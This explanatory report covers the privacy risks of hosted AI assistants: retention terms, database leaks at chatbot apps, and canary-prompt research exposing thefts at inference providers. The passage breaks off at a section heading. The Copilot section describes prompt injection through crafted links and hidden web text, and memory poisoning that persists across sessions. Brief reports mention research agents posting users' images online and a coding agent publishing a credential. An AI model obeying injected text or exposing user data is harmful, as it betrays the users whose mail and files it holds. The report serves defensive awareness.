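# Risks of giving personal data to AI assistants hosted by a vendor: leaks, staff access and provider misconduct

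## What a hosted assistant stores and who can reach it

A hosted assistant is an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that runs on a company's servers rather than the user's device. The vendor is the company whose assistant the user signs up for and whose terms the user accepts. About half of American adults say they have used an AI tool, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

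People tell these assistants about medical symptoms, legal trouble and money worries, and share half-written letters with them. The text has to reach the vendor's servers in readable form before the model can answer, and much of it stays there, sometimes for years. The harm that a break-in, a curious employee or a change of company policy can do depends on what the servers hold at that moment and who can read it.

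### One message, from the phone and back

Suppose a woman types to an AI assistant on her phone, "The new tablets make me dizzy. Can I still drive to the hearing on Thursday?" She has linked her calendar to the assistant and left its memory on, so it keeps notes about her and reuses them across conversations.

The user and the app can both read the text on the phone. Before sending it, the app encrypts it, scrambling the text so that only a computer with the right key can restore it. The user's mobile operator can see that the phone is exchanging data with the vendor but cannot see the words. That protection ends at the vendor's server, which has the key and turns the message back into plain text.

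A language model starts each answer with no record of what came before, so the vendor's software adds other text to her question before sending it to the model. This text includes the vendor's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, memory notes, passages from uploaded files and, in this case, Thursday's calendar entry with the name of the court.

The model may run on the vendor's own machines or on the servers of an inference provider, a company the user may never hear of. Some vendors also use a router, a service that receives a prompt (the text submitted to the model) and passes it to one of several inference providers. The machine that runs the model needs the text in readable form because the model calculates with the words themselves. A router that reads prompts to decide where to send them also needs readable text.

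If the assistant searches the web to answer a question, the search engine receives part of the question too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the assistants' web queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The assistants took query terms from earlier in the conversation as well as from the latest prompt. A search about dizziness and driving could therefore include the name of a drug that the woman mentioned ten minutes before.

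Automated filters check the exchange for signs of abuse and may record a score. The vendor then sends the encrypted answer back to the phone and stores the conversation on its servers.

### Where the copies stay

The chat history is the copy that the user can see. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving a ChatGPT conversation removes it from the main list but does not change its retention period, which is how long the vendor keeps it, including any time after the user deletes it. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately, in an area called Library or Space, and deleting only the chat leaves that file in place.

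Linking mail and calendars to an assistant also leaves copies with the vendor. A ChatGPT user who disconnects Gmail or Google Drive stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that already used the data until the user deletes them. The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a similar rule. Google adds that when a user deletes an email, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the deletion. These copies include the words of people who wrote to the user but never accepted the vendor's terms.

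According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage rules, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down under one of Claude's answers lets Anthropic store another copy of the entire related conversation for up to five years. Backups can also delay deletion, and OpenAI's notes for business customers allow up to 30 more days for a deleted Library file.

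Training sets are the hardest of these places to delete data from. Deleting a conversation does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Anthropic excludes deleted chats from future training, but their data remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

### What encryption stops

Vendors usually advertise two kinds of encryption. Encryption in transit protects messages between phone and server. Encryption at rest protects the stored copy, so someone who steals a disk can't read it. In both cases the vendor's systems ordinarily have the keys, because they have to decrypt the text to answer it, show it in the chat history or search it for abuse. A staff member with the right permissions can therefore read the text, as can an attacker who has stolen that person's login.

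Anthropic says it encrypts Claude users' data in transit and at rest. This encryption is not meant to prevent Anthropic itself from reading the data, and the company says it lets designated members of its safety team read conversations when they need to enforce the usage policy.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation have the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. When two people use a messaging app such as Signal, the ends are their phones. In a conversation with a hosted assistant, one end is the model, which runs on a server that the vendor or its supplier controls, so that company would still receive readable text. Google warns that it does not end-to-end encrypt messages that users create and send with the Gemini app. Reducing the company's access takes a different technique, such as confidential computing, which runs software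 in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read.

Most users rely on the vendor's rules about access rather than a technical barrier. OpenAI says authorised staff and outside service providers may open a ChatGPT user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve models. It says it logs all such access. Human review, the authorised reading of conversations to improve a model or check for abuse, is thus a normal part of the service. OpenAI and Google ask users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

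### Retention periods and training defaults in 2026

The table gives the terms for personal accounts. The training row also draws on Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026).

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat the user leaves alone | Stays until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No end date given |
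| A chat the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security, law and de-identified copies | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions for law and rule-breaking |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days; no training | 72 hours; no training | No training |
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | If the user allows it, or if safety systems flag the chat |
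| Copies for training | No period given | Up to 3 years for reviewed data | Up to 5 years, de-identified |

The 30 days for ChatGPT and Claude start when the user deletes a chat. A two-year-old chat that the user has not deleted may still be stored in full. Gemini has an automatic limit, but it does not cover copies that reviewers have read, because Google has already disconnected them from the user's account and does not remove them when the user clears the history.

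Privacy settings can also disable features. If a user turns off "Keep activity", Google stores future Gemini chats for only 72 hours and doesn't use them for training unless the user sends feedback. But the user also can't link Gemini to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so anyone who wants Gemini to search their mail must accept the longer storage.

Whether Claude trains on chats "by default" is open to dispute. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept the data indefinitely. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which introduced the five-year retention period, presents training as a choice that new users make at sign-up. A user who clicked through that screen may not know whether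 training is on.

Business accounts have different terms. OpenAI does not train on content from its business products unless the organisation agrees, and Anthropic has the same default. For business customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic automatically deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?* However, the organisation gets some of the control that a private user would have. On a work or school account, the administrator sets how long Gemini keeps chats, and Google notes that the user may not be able to see this period.

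Some organisations also obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the company does not store prompts and answers after processing a request. Claude's consumer plans do not include it. Even for businesses, the promise can have limits. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers with ZDR. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests.

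Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) reports that in November the company opened a public test of a system meant to combine misuse detection with zero data retention (ZDR). In it, customers describe keeping the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the detection. A stored copy can therefore still exist, held by the customer. Under any form of ZDR, the text is readable on the server while the model processes it.

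### Why conversations and memory reveal so much

A search query is usually a few keywords, but a prompt often includes the user's circumstances because a fuller account gets a better answer. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) draws this contrast and gives medical symptoms, legal situations and financial concerns as examples of what prompts contain. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a critique of the European Commission's plan for anonymising Google search data, calls prompts "much more disclosive" than traditional queries.

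In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Sensitive topics are also common in records of actual use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected about 138,000 conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 300 paid volunteers. Health was the largest topic at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%, and mental health made up another 5.7%. The volunteers were regular users with at least 100 conversations each, so lighter users may differ.

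Some traits, though, are easier to infer from searches than from chats. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers tried to infer the traits of 212 Indian users from their ChatGPT, Google and YouTube records. They scored each attempt with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches did better on gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches on religion (0.83). Conversations mostly add the story around a fact, such as why someone fears a diagnosis and whom they have not told.

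An assistant's memory feature condenses a user's chats into notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law. For 96% of the entries, a search for words such as "remember" and "store" found no request from the user to remember anything, though it may have missed requests worded differently. Personal data appeared in 28% of the entries and psychological details, such as fears or intentions, in 52%. Of the 80 participants, 35% had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with the human checkers on personal data only 74% of the time on average.

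Notes of this kind can identify someone without a name. An invented example:

- Runs the only veterinary practice on her island.
- Swam for the national team as a teenager.
- Has twin sons who start school in September.
- Has not told her husband about a gambling debt.

Someone with a map and an old sports page could identify her from the first two notes, and would then know that the secret in the fourth is hers. Software can now do much of this searching. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed the direct identifiers and asked AI models to name the speakers. The five best set-ups, all with web search, correctly named 47% to 48% of them.

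That rate is probably too high for the general public, since Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify 43 matches (3.4%), but they had no list of true identities to show how many they had missed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also reports re-identifying people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. So a vendor's promise to disconnect chats from the account before reviewers see them offers limited protection to a user whose text contains unusual details.

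### Two rough calculations

The longer a vendor keeps messages, the more of them a thief can steal. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day. If the vendor erases each message after 30 days, a thief who copies the database gets 20 × 30 = 600 of this user's messages. If the vendor keeps them for five years, the thief gets 20 × 365 × 5 = 36,500, about 60 times as many. If the vendor never erases them, the total keeps growing. These figures exclude the assistant's answers, uploaded files and memory notes.

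If each company that handles a prompt has a 1% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others, the user's yearly risk with one company is 1%. With four companies, such as a vendor, a cloud host, a router and an inference provider, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%.

Treating the companies as independent ignores what they have in common. They may rent from the same cloud host or use the same faulty software, and one stolen password may open several of them. Such links lower the chance of at least one breach but raise the chance that several companies are breached in the same year. With independent companies, two or more are breached in the same year only about 0.06% of the time. In the extreme case where all four always fail together, the chance of at least one breach and the chance of two or more are both 1%. Giving every company the same 1% risk is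 also a simplification, because a small supplier may be much easier to break into than a large vendor.

### Four routes of exposure

Outside attackers can break into a database, steal a login or trick the assistant into handing over what it can read. Suppliers receive conversations because the vendor needs their services, and trackers, which are code from other companies that runs in the chat page, can report what a visitor does there. Insiders, meaning employees or contractors whose jobs give them access to users' data, may misuse or mishandle it. The vendor can also expose data through its own decisions, for example to keep chats longer, train on them or send them to a new partner. Many such decisions are lawful and appear in the terms. A vendor or an inference provider commits provider misconduct when it breaks the law or its own stated promises about users' data.

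## Breaches from outside: the Chat & Ask AI database and the Copilot link flaw

If a vendor misconfigures its database, outsiders can reach stored conversations without stealing a password or breaking any encryption. In January 2026 an independent security researcher found that the maker of Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app for phones, had left its users' conversations open in this way. Such an exposure does not mean that anyone copied the data, and the database's owner may be unable to find out whether anyone did.

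### An app built on other companies' models

The Turkish developer Codeway makes Chat & Ask AI, which it says has more than 50 million users. The app is a "wrapper", meaning that Codeway provides the screen, the account and the chat history, while models from larger companies write the answers. Users can choose among OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Someone who talks to Claude through the app is therefore Codeway's customer, and Codeway has its own copy of the conversation. Changing the settings in a separate Claude account does not affect that copy.

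In 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the researcher, who goes by Harry, reported having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Each user's file contained their complete timestamped chat history, the name they had given the chatbot, their settings and the model they had chosen. People had asked the app about suicide, writing a suicide note and making methamphetamine.

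*iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here’s How to Stop It* (Volvoikar, 2026) reported that the records also included names and email addresses, and TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* reported that they included phone numbers. Anyone who finds an email address beside a conversation does not need the re-identification methods that Wen and Li tested.

Harry told Codeway about the fault on 20 January. He said the company fixed it within hours, both in Chat & Ask AI and in its other apps, where the same mistake had exposed users. Maiberg (2026) gives this timetable in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*, an extract from the 404 Media article. Codeway did not answer the reporter's request for comment.

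Codeway's website had promised "enterprise-grade security" and listed an SSL certificate and compliance with European privacy law and ISO standards. An SSL certificate is used to encrypt data in transit, so it doesn't affect who can open the stored copy.

### How one wrong rule opens every chat

Codeway's mistake was in how it used Firebase, a set of services that Google rents to app developers. Firebase includes user accounts, a database and file storage, so a small team can launch an app without building its own server software.

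In an older design, a phone app sends each request to the developer's server, which checks who is asking and then fetches the data. An app that uses Firebase can instead contact the database directly. The developer writes a short set of conditions, called Security Rules, and Firebase checks every request against them. If the rules are wrong, there may be no other check.

The address of the database cannot serve as a secret. The app needs it to load a user's chats, so every copy of the app contains it, and anyone can install the app. Everything then depends on the condition that the developer has set:

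| Condition for reading a chat | Which outsiders can read a given user's chats |
|---|---|
| The account making the request must own the chat | None |
| The person must be signed in to some account | Anyone who creates an account |
| No condition | Anyone who has the address |

The condition in the middle row requires only that a user sign in, which identifies the account making a request but does not establish its right to the data. The condition looks safe to a hurried developer because it shuts out people who have not signed in. According to 404 Media, Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in many apps such a user can then reach the storage that holds everyone's data.

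Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the case in the bottom row as one of the most common Firebase mistakes. With fully public rules, a stranger can change or delete data as well as read it. The two reports differ on whether a stranger needed an account, but the result for the user is much the same.

Once a request meets the condition, Firebase returns the chats as readable text. Encryption at rest does not prevent this, because the database decrypts the stored copy for every request the rules allow. A stranger can also automate the requests and collect the chats of millions of people.

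A developer can easily miss this kind of fault because the app works normally for every customer, requesting only that customer's own chats. The mistake becomes visible when someone requests another person's chats, which an ordinary user never does. The repair can be as small as rewriting the condition, which may be why Codeway needed only hours to fix it.

### Three counts of the same exposure

Other published figures differ from Harry's. He also runs Firehound, a public directory of apps that expose their users' data, which several news outlets attribute to the security laboratory CovertLabs. Chat & Ask AI was at the top of that directory, which listed more exposed data but fewer affected people than Harry's other numbers. *Two-Minute Recap* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer, lists the Turkish data protection authority's January breach notices, which include one for Codeway with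 a far lower figure.

| Origin of the count | Users | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Harry's account to 404 Media | More than 25 million | 300 million messages |
| Firehound directory | More than 18 million | 406 million records, of which 380 million were messages |
| Notice of the Turkish authority | 3,700 | No total |

Part of the gap between 300 million and 406 million arises because Harry's figure is for messages and Firehound's is for records, which can be any database entry, such as an account's settings. About 26 million of Firehound's records were not messages. The remaining 380 million still exceed Harry's 300 million, although Firehound's figure for users is lower. This means about 12 messages per user in Harry's figures and about 21 in Firehound's.

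No single correction explains both differences. Harry may have counted on different days, or included accounts in one total that he left out of the other, such as people who installed the app but never wrote anything. The published reports do not settle which explanation is right. Both large counts come from the same researcher, so they are not independent measurements. The reports support only a rough estimate of hundreds of millions of messages from around 20 million people.

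The Turkish figure of 3,700 is harder to interpret and may cover only people in Türkiye. In the same list of notices, the entry for the rail-pass company Eurail counts only the 8,823 affected people who live in the country, but Codeway's entry mentions no such limit. The 3,700 can't be the worldwide number of people whose chats were copied, because Harry alone extracted the data of 60,000 users.

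The only copying on record is Harry's sample of about a million messages, which he analysed before reporting the fault. The 300 million figure is the number of messages that he, or anyone else who found the database, could have copied. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that the database may have been vulnerable for a long time before the repair and that it is difficult to determine whether other people copied it. Criminal theft therefore can't be ruled out, although there is no evidence of it.

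### The scan of other iPhone apps

Harry built a tool that searches apps for the same weakness, and the Firehound directory displays the results. Heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reported that the directory listed 198 iPhone apps in January 2026 and that data had been accessible in 196 of them. This 99% share doesn't apply to iPhone apps in general because, according to a description carried by 9to5Mac, the project had already identified the 198 as leaking.

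It is unclear how the apps came to be examined. According to heise online, the focus was apparently on AI apps, though the directory also included apps for health and fitness, graphics, education and entertainment.

Malwarebytes reports that 103 of the 200 iPhone apps Harry scanned had the Firebase fault found in Codeway's app, and that together they exposed tens of millions of files. It does not explain how he chose the 200, so the share may not hold for the App Store as a whole. A random sample would imply that between 45% and 58% of all apps there had the fault, but a selection weighted towards quickly built AI apps would push the share up.

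Apple's review of new apps does not protect iPhone owners from this, although many assume it does. Apple examines the app, but the fault is in the developer's settings on Google's servers, which the developer can change at any time after the review.

An app's absence from the Firehound directory isn't much assurance that it is safe, either. Harry removes an app once its developer confirms the repair, as he did with Codeway's. An unlisted app may be sound or repaired, or he may never have scanned it.

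### 302.ai: files in an open storage area

Nine months later, another intermediary, 302.ai, left its customers' data open. It sells access to models including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at the security news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud that anyone could open.

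The files came to 22.72 terabytes, about 98% of which was pictures, video and sound. Just over 144,000 of the files, less than 1%, were chat logs. Their small share is a poor guide to the harm, because they contained the prompts and answers, with the time and the model used, and some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. More than 26,000 compressed archives contained more conversations and the files people had attached to them. The number of logs is not comparable with the number of messages at Chat & Ask AI, since one log can hold a long conversation.

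Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. Chat & Ask AI's users had installed the app that exposed them, but the people writing to this chatbot had only contacted a shop. 302.ai stored their questions, although they had no particular reason to know it existed, let alone to read its terms.

Cybernews was not certain how the storage area came to be open, but thought it was probably an accident. Its researchers contacted 302.ai, and the data then went offline. They found no evidence that anyone with bad intentions had opened or downloaded the files. Codeway's data was also left open with no known theft.

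The fault was in 302.ai's own storage and does not imply a breach at the companies whose models it resold. However, thefts from inference providers also occur. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) cites a report by the security company Dragos that at least three providers had suffered breaches.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

Codeway and 302.ai resell models from much larger companies. Going directly to those companies avoids creating one extra copy of the data, but large vendors have also exposed users' data.

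On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users were seeing the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch data from a cache, a fast temporary store for information that a service needs often. Users' requests to the cache travelled over shared connections. If one user's request stopped at the wrong moment, its reply could remain in the connection and go to the next person whose request used that connection.

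In its account a few days later, OpenAI added that some people might also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, another user might have seen their name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their card. Nobody had attacked ChatGPT, and the people who received the data had not looked for it.

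IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (September 2026) reported a more recent failure at OpenAI, which happened without any outsider's involvement. The company disclosed that its research agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had posted 53 images from users to outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI said it could not trace the images to individual users.

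### The Copilot link

A flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot could have let an attacker steal data without access to any database, because Copilot itself could collect the data and send it out. The security company Varonis published the details in August 2026 in *CoSnitch*, which concerns Copilot Personal, the version for private users.

The attack began with a link that led to Copilot's genuine website and contained text written by the attacker. When a signed-in user opened the link, Copilot immediately acted on the text as though the user had typed it. The text could instruct Copilot to search the accounts the user had linked to it and send the results to a server the attacker controlled. The attack continued even if the user closed the page straight away.

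The usual advice to check that a link's address belongs to the real company would not have helped, because the address was Microsoft's own. The user still had to be signed in and click the link. An attacker would have needed to get a link to each victim, whereas one visitor to Codeway's database could have read millions of people's chats. But a single successful link could expose data well beyond the victim's conversations with the assistant.

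Varonis found part of the flaw by asking Copilot about itself. Copilot said such an attack was impossible, but its explanations included technical details that the researchers then used to carry out the attack.

### What prompt injection is

The model receives one long run of text containing the user's question, whatever the vendor's software adds to it, and any web page or email the assistant has opened. It cannot reliably tell which sentences are requests from the user and which are only material to read.

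Prompt injection takes advantage of this. Someone hides text in a link, page or message, and an assistant that reads it treats it as an instruction. For example, a restaurant could add white text to a white page on its website, instructing AI assistants to describe it as the best in town. A person wouldn't see the text, but an assistant comparing restaurants would read it along with the menu and may follow it. The technique becomes dangerous when the hidden instruction concerns the user's data and the assistant has access to it.

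Vendors can filter out suspicious wording, but an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways. They can also limit what an assistant may do without the user's approval, so that a hidden instruction has less effect even when the assistant follows it. The CoSnitch link worked because Copilot started without waiting for the user to confirm.

Copilot has had several such flaws. The Next Web describes an earlier one-click attack called Reprompt, which a Varonis researcher reported to Microsoft in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed in January 2026. It also describes another, SearchLeak, which affected the business version. EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in 2025, required no click because the instructions were in documents that Copilot processed automatically. It received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Each repair fixed one particular path, and researchers later found others.

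### Why linked mail and memory raise the stakes

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the assistant can read and where it can send it. An assistant with no linked accounts and no memory can leak little more than the current conversation. In Varonis's tests, Copilot could search a linked Gmail account and read whole messages, including some with passwords and password-reset links. A thief can use these to enter accounts unrelated to the assistant. Calendar entries show where a person will be, when and with whom.

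The attack did not require a fault in Gmail, because the user had given Copilot permission to read the mail and Copilot used that permission on the attacker's behalf. United Nations University therefore compares the possible damage from one wrong click to that of an account takeover.

An assistant's memory adds to the danger because an attacker can read it, and notes about someone's health, family and plans are quicker to use than years of chats.

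An attacker can also write to a user's Copilot memory. Varonis prepared a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal summary but also silently saved the researchers' instruction in that memory. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* explains that such an entry carries over into later sessions and can repeatedly trigger actions such as data theft. Changing the password, the standard response to a break-in, does not remove the entry; the user has to find it in the memory settings and delete it.

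### The repair, and whether anyone used the flaw

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Codeway had fixed its database within hours, but correcting a database rule is simpler than changing how an assistant handles links, web pages and memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, and that the company had not explained how the fix works.

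Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its own tests. That is only partly reassuring, because Varonis also reports that Copilot's request to the attacker's server looks like any other page it fetches, and that the change to memory leaves no trace in the tools companies use to detect intrusions. Microsoft, whose servers handled the requests, is better placed to know whether the attack was used. Varonis also has a commercial interest, because it sells data-security products. The flaw could have given an attacker a user's mail, files and memory, but nobody has identified a victim.

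Fixing Copilot also may not delete an instruction that someone planted before August 2026. United Nations University recommends that Copilot Personal users review their memory settings monthly and disconnect apps they do not need.

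## Two million planted secrets: what happened to prompts at inference providers

People had knowingly signed up for Chat & Ask AI and Copilot, the products with the faults described above. A conversation can also leak after it leaves the app, at an inference provider that the app doesn't name. The user can't see this happen, and the vendor may not notice either, because a copied prompt still gets a normal answer.

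HD Moore, chief research officer of the American security company Dragos, devised a way to detect such copying. From July to November 2026, his team sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets, and watched for anyone trying to use those secrets. On 19 November, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that attackers had broken into three inference providers and were stealing prompts. Other prompts had leaked without any break-in.

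### Routers and resellers

A router lets a developer offer several AI models in one app without opening an account with each company that runs them. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes OpenRouter as a middleman that gives developers a single connection to more than 600 models at more than 80 providers. The developer asks for a model, and OpenRouter chooses a provider by price, speed or quality.

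Several providers can offer the same model because some AI laboratories publish their models for anyone to run. But a company that sells access to a model may not run it itself. It may be a reseller that passes each request to another company and charges a little more, and the customer gets the same kind of answer either way.

A message typed into a phone app might travel from the app's developer to a router, then to a reseller, then to the provider that runs the model. According to Dragos, every company along the way can see the whole prompt and answer.

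### Secrets that existed in one place only

A canary credential is a fake password, key or link planted in only one place, so any use of it shows that someone or something read that place. Moore's canaries included passwords for remote computers, private web links and keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action. The links and passwords led to servers that Dragos controlled.

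Each secret went into one prompt, sent once to one provider. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos could match each attempted use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. Such keys are long random strings, so guessing can't explain the results.

A single used key proves that the prompt leaked, but several companies may have handled that prompt. Comparing many prompts narrows the search. In this invented example, the researchers send four prompts through two routers to two providers:

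| Route of the prompt | Did anyone use its key? |
|---|---|
| Router A to provider X | Yes |
| Router B to provider X | Yes |
| Router A to provider Y | No |
| Router B to provider Y | No |

The leak is probably at provider X, since a leak at router A should also have exposed the third prompt. Four prompts are too few to be sure, but hundreds that follow the same pattern are hard to explain any other way. The comparison also helps rule out a leak at Dragos itself, which would have exposed keys sent to many providers.

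The method detects a leak only when someone tries to use a planted key. It misses anyone who copies prompts and sells them, or reads them out of curiosity. Moore's results are therefore a minimum, and a provider where nobody used a key may still have leaked prompts.

### Tracing where the prompts went

The researchers needed to identify the routes before comparing them, so they put the address of an image on a Dragos server into each request. When a system along the way fetched the image, the server recorded that system's internet address and the time.

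They also sent slightly faulty requests, which a provider answers with an error message. Each router that passes the error back wraps it in its own message, so the layers reveal the chain of companies that handled the request. Moore compares the technique to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines between two computers on the internet.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. Such a system may be harmless, for example a known provider's rented server, but customers who don't know it exists cannot ask what it stores. In one case, Dragos found that a router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers. The router's operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

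The tracing would also miss any system that ignores the image and passes errors back unchanged, so some routes may have been longer than the results show.

### Thefts at three providers

The earliest of the three breaches dates from mid-July 2026. None of the providers knew about the thefts until Moore told them in November.

In the largest breach, attackers took about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. Dragos had sent each key only once, to that provider, and the attackers stole every request Dragos sent there during those periods. They tried some of the keys within hours. They searched the empty accounts for files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and tried to add their own users so they could return later. The stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports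 that one key planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later.

Someone almost immediately used secrets from two of the providers together, from a single rented server, so one attacker appears to have had access to both providers at once. Breaches at different providers are therefore not always independent.

Dragos's prompts were bait, but the providers were also handling real customers' requests. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those too. This is plausible, since someone who copies every request has no reason to leave out the real ones. No one has published a count of the customers affected.

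The 200 keys correspond to one in 10,000 of the prompts that Dragos sent. That fraction doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk, because it covers only the largest breach and only the thefts Dragos could detect, and because Dragos chose where to send its prompts. For a customer of that provider in late October, theft may have been almost certain at some moments and impossible at others.

### Why zero data retention can fail

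Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention (ZDR). According to Moore, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

Once a provider's server has decrypted a request, it checks the customer's account and rejects the request or passes it to the model. A zero data retention (ZDR) setting tells the provider's own software not to save the text afterwards. An attacker who controls the receiving server can copy the text before the account check, and the ZDR setting has no effect on that copy.

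Dragos thinks the largest theft worked this way. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker can't have copied them from the machine running the model. Dragos concludes that the attacker copied the keys at the provider's "front door".

KBY Technologies points out that this is Dragos's interpretation and not a confirmed cause. Another possibility is that an attacker stole a log of incoming requests. Providers often keep such logs to investigate faults, and a log that included the rejected requests would have contained the same keys.

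Attackers also stole ZDR prompts in the other two breaches, but the published accounts mention rejected requests only in the largest one. At the other two providers, the attackers may have copied prompts as they arrived, or the providers may have stored prompts they had promised not to store. Customers would lose the same data either way, but only storing the prompts would be provider misconduct.

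A theft at the inference provider Together AI shows that stored copies of prompts remain a danger. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company saved samples of customers' prompts in June and July to test its software. Its AI coding agent then published a credential for the private store that held them in a public code repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider also tested secrets found in the samples.

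The dates would fit Moore's earliest breach, but Dragos has not said whether Together AI is one of its three providers. Either way, the outsider could download the samples only because the company had kept them. A promise not to store prompts would have prevented this theft if it had covered the samples and the company had honored it.

ZDR can also cover less than a customer expects. DigitalOcean, which sells access to models, excludes its file-upload service from ZDR and stores uploaded files until the customer deletes them. When it passes data to another company's model, that company's policies apply.

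### Resellers who kept the prompts

Dragos also found people reading prompts at an open marketplace, where anyone can sell access to a model and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. A seller can turn on request logging, a normal feature of server software, and then read and keep everything customers send.

The sellers whom Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and tried login pages by hand. One person in France, using a Mac, typed in passwords from two prompts to try to get into a Dragos server. An automated security scan is unlikely to do this, so the clearest evidence of people reading prompts comes from the marketplace.

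Choosing the cheapest seller may make the problem worse. A seller that makes money from prompts can afford to charge less for answers, which attracts more prompts. Dragos doesn't show that any seller worked this way, and it has not named the marketplace or said that OpenRouter owns it.

Warnings about resellers predate the experiment. In June, China's Ministry of State Security cautioned developers about unofficial services that pass requests to foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry was concerned about privacy breaches and illegal trade in data, though it may also have wanted to discourage the use of foreign AI.

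Rašić argues that what happened at OpenRouter's providers was not a security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. That describes the marketplace sellers well, but not the three providers that did not know attackers had broken in.

### Links opened at a Chinese laboratory

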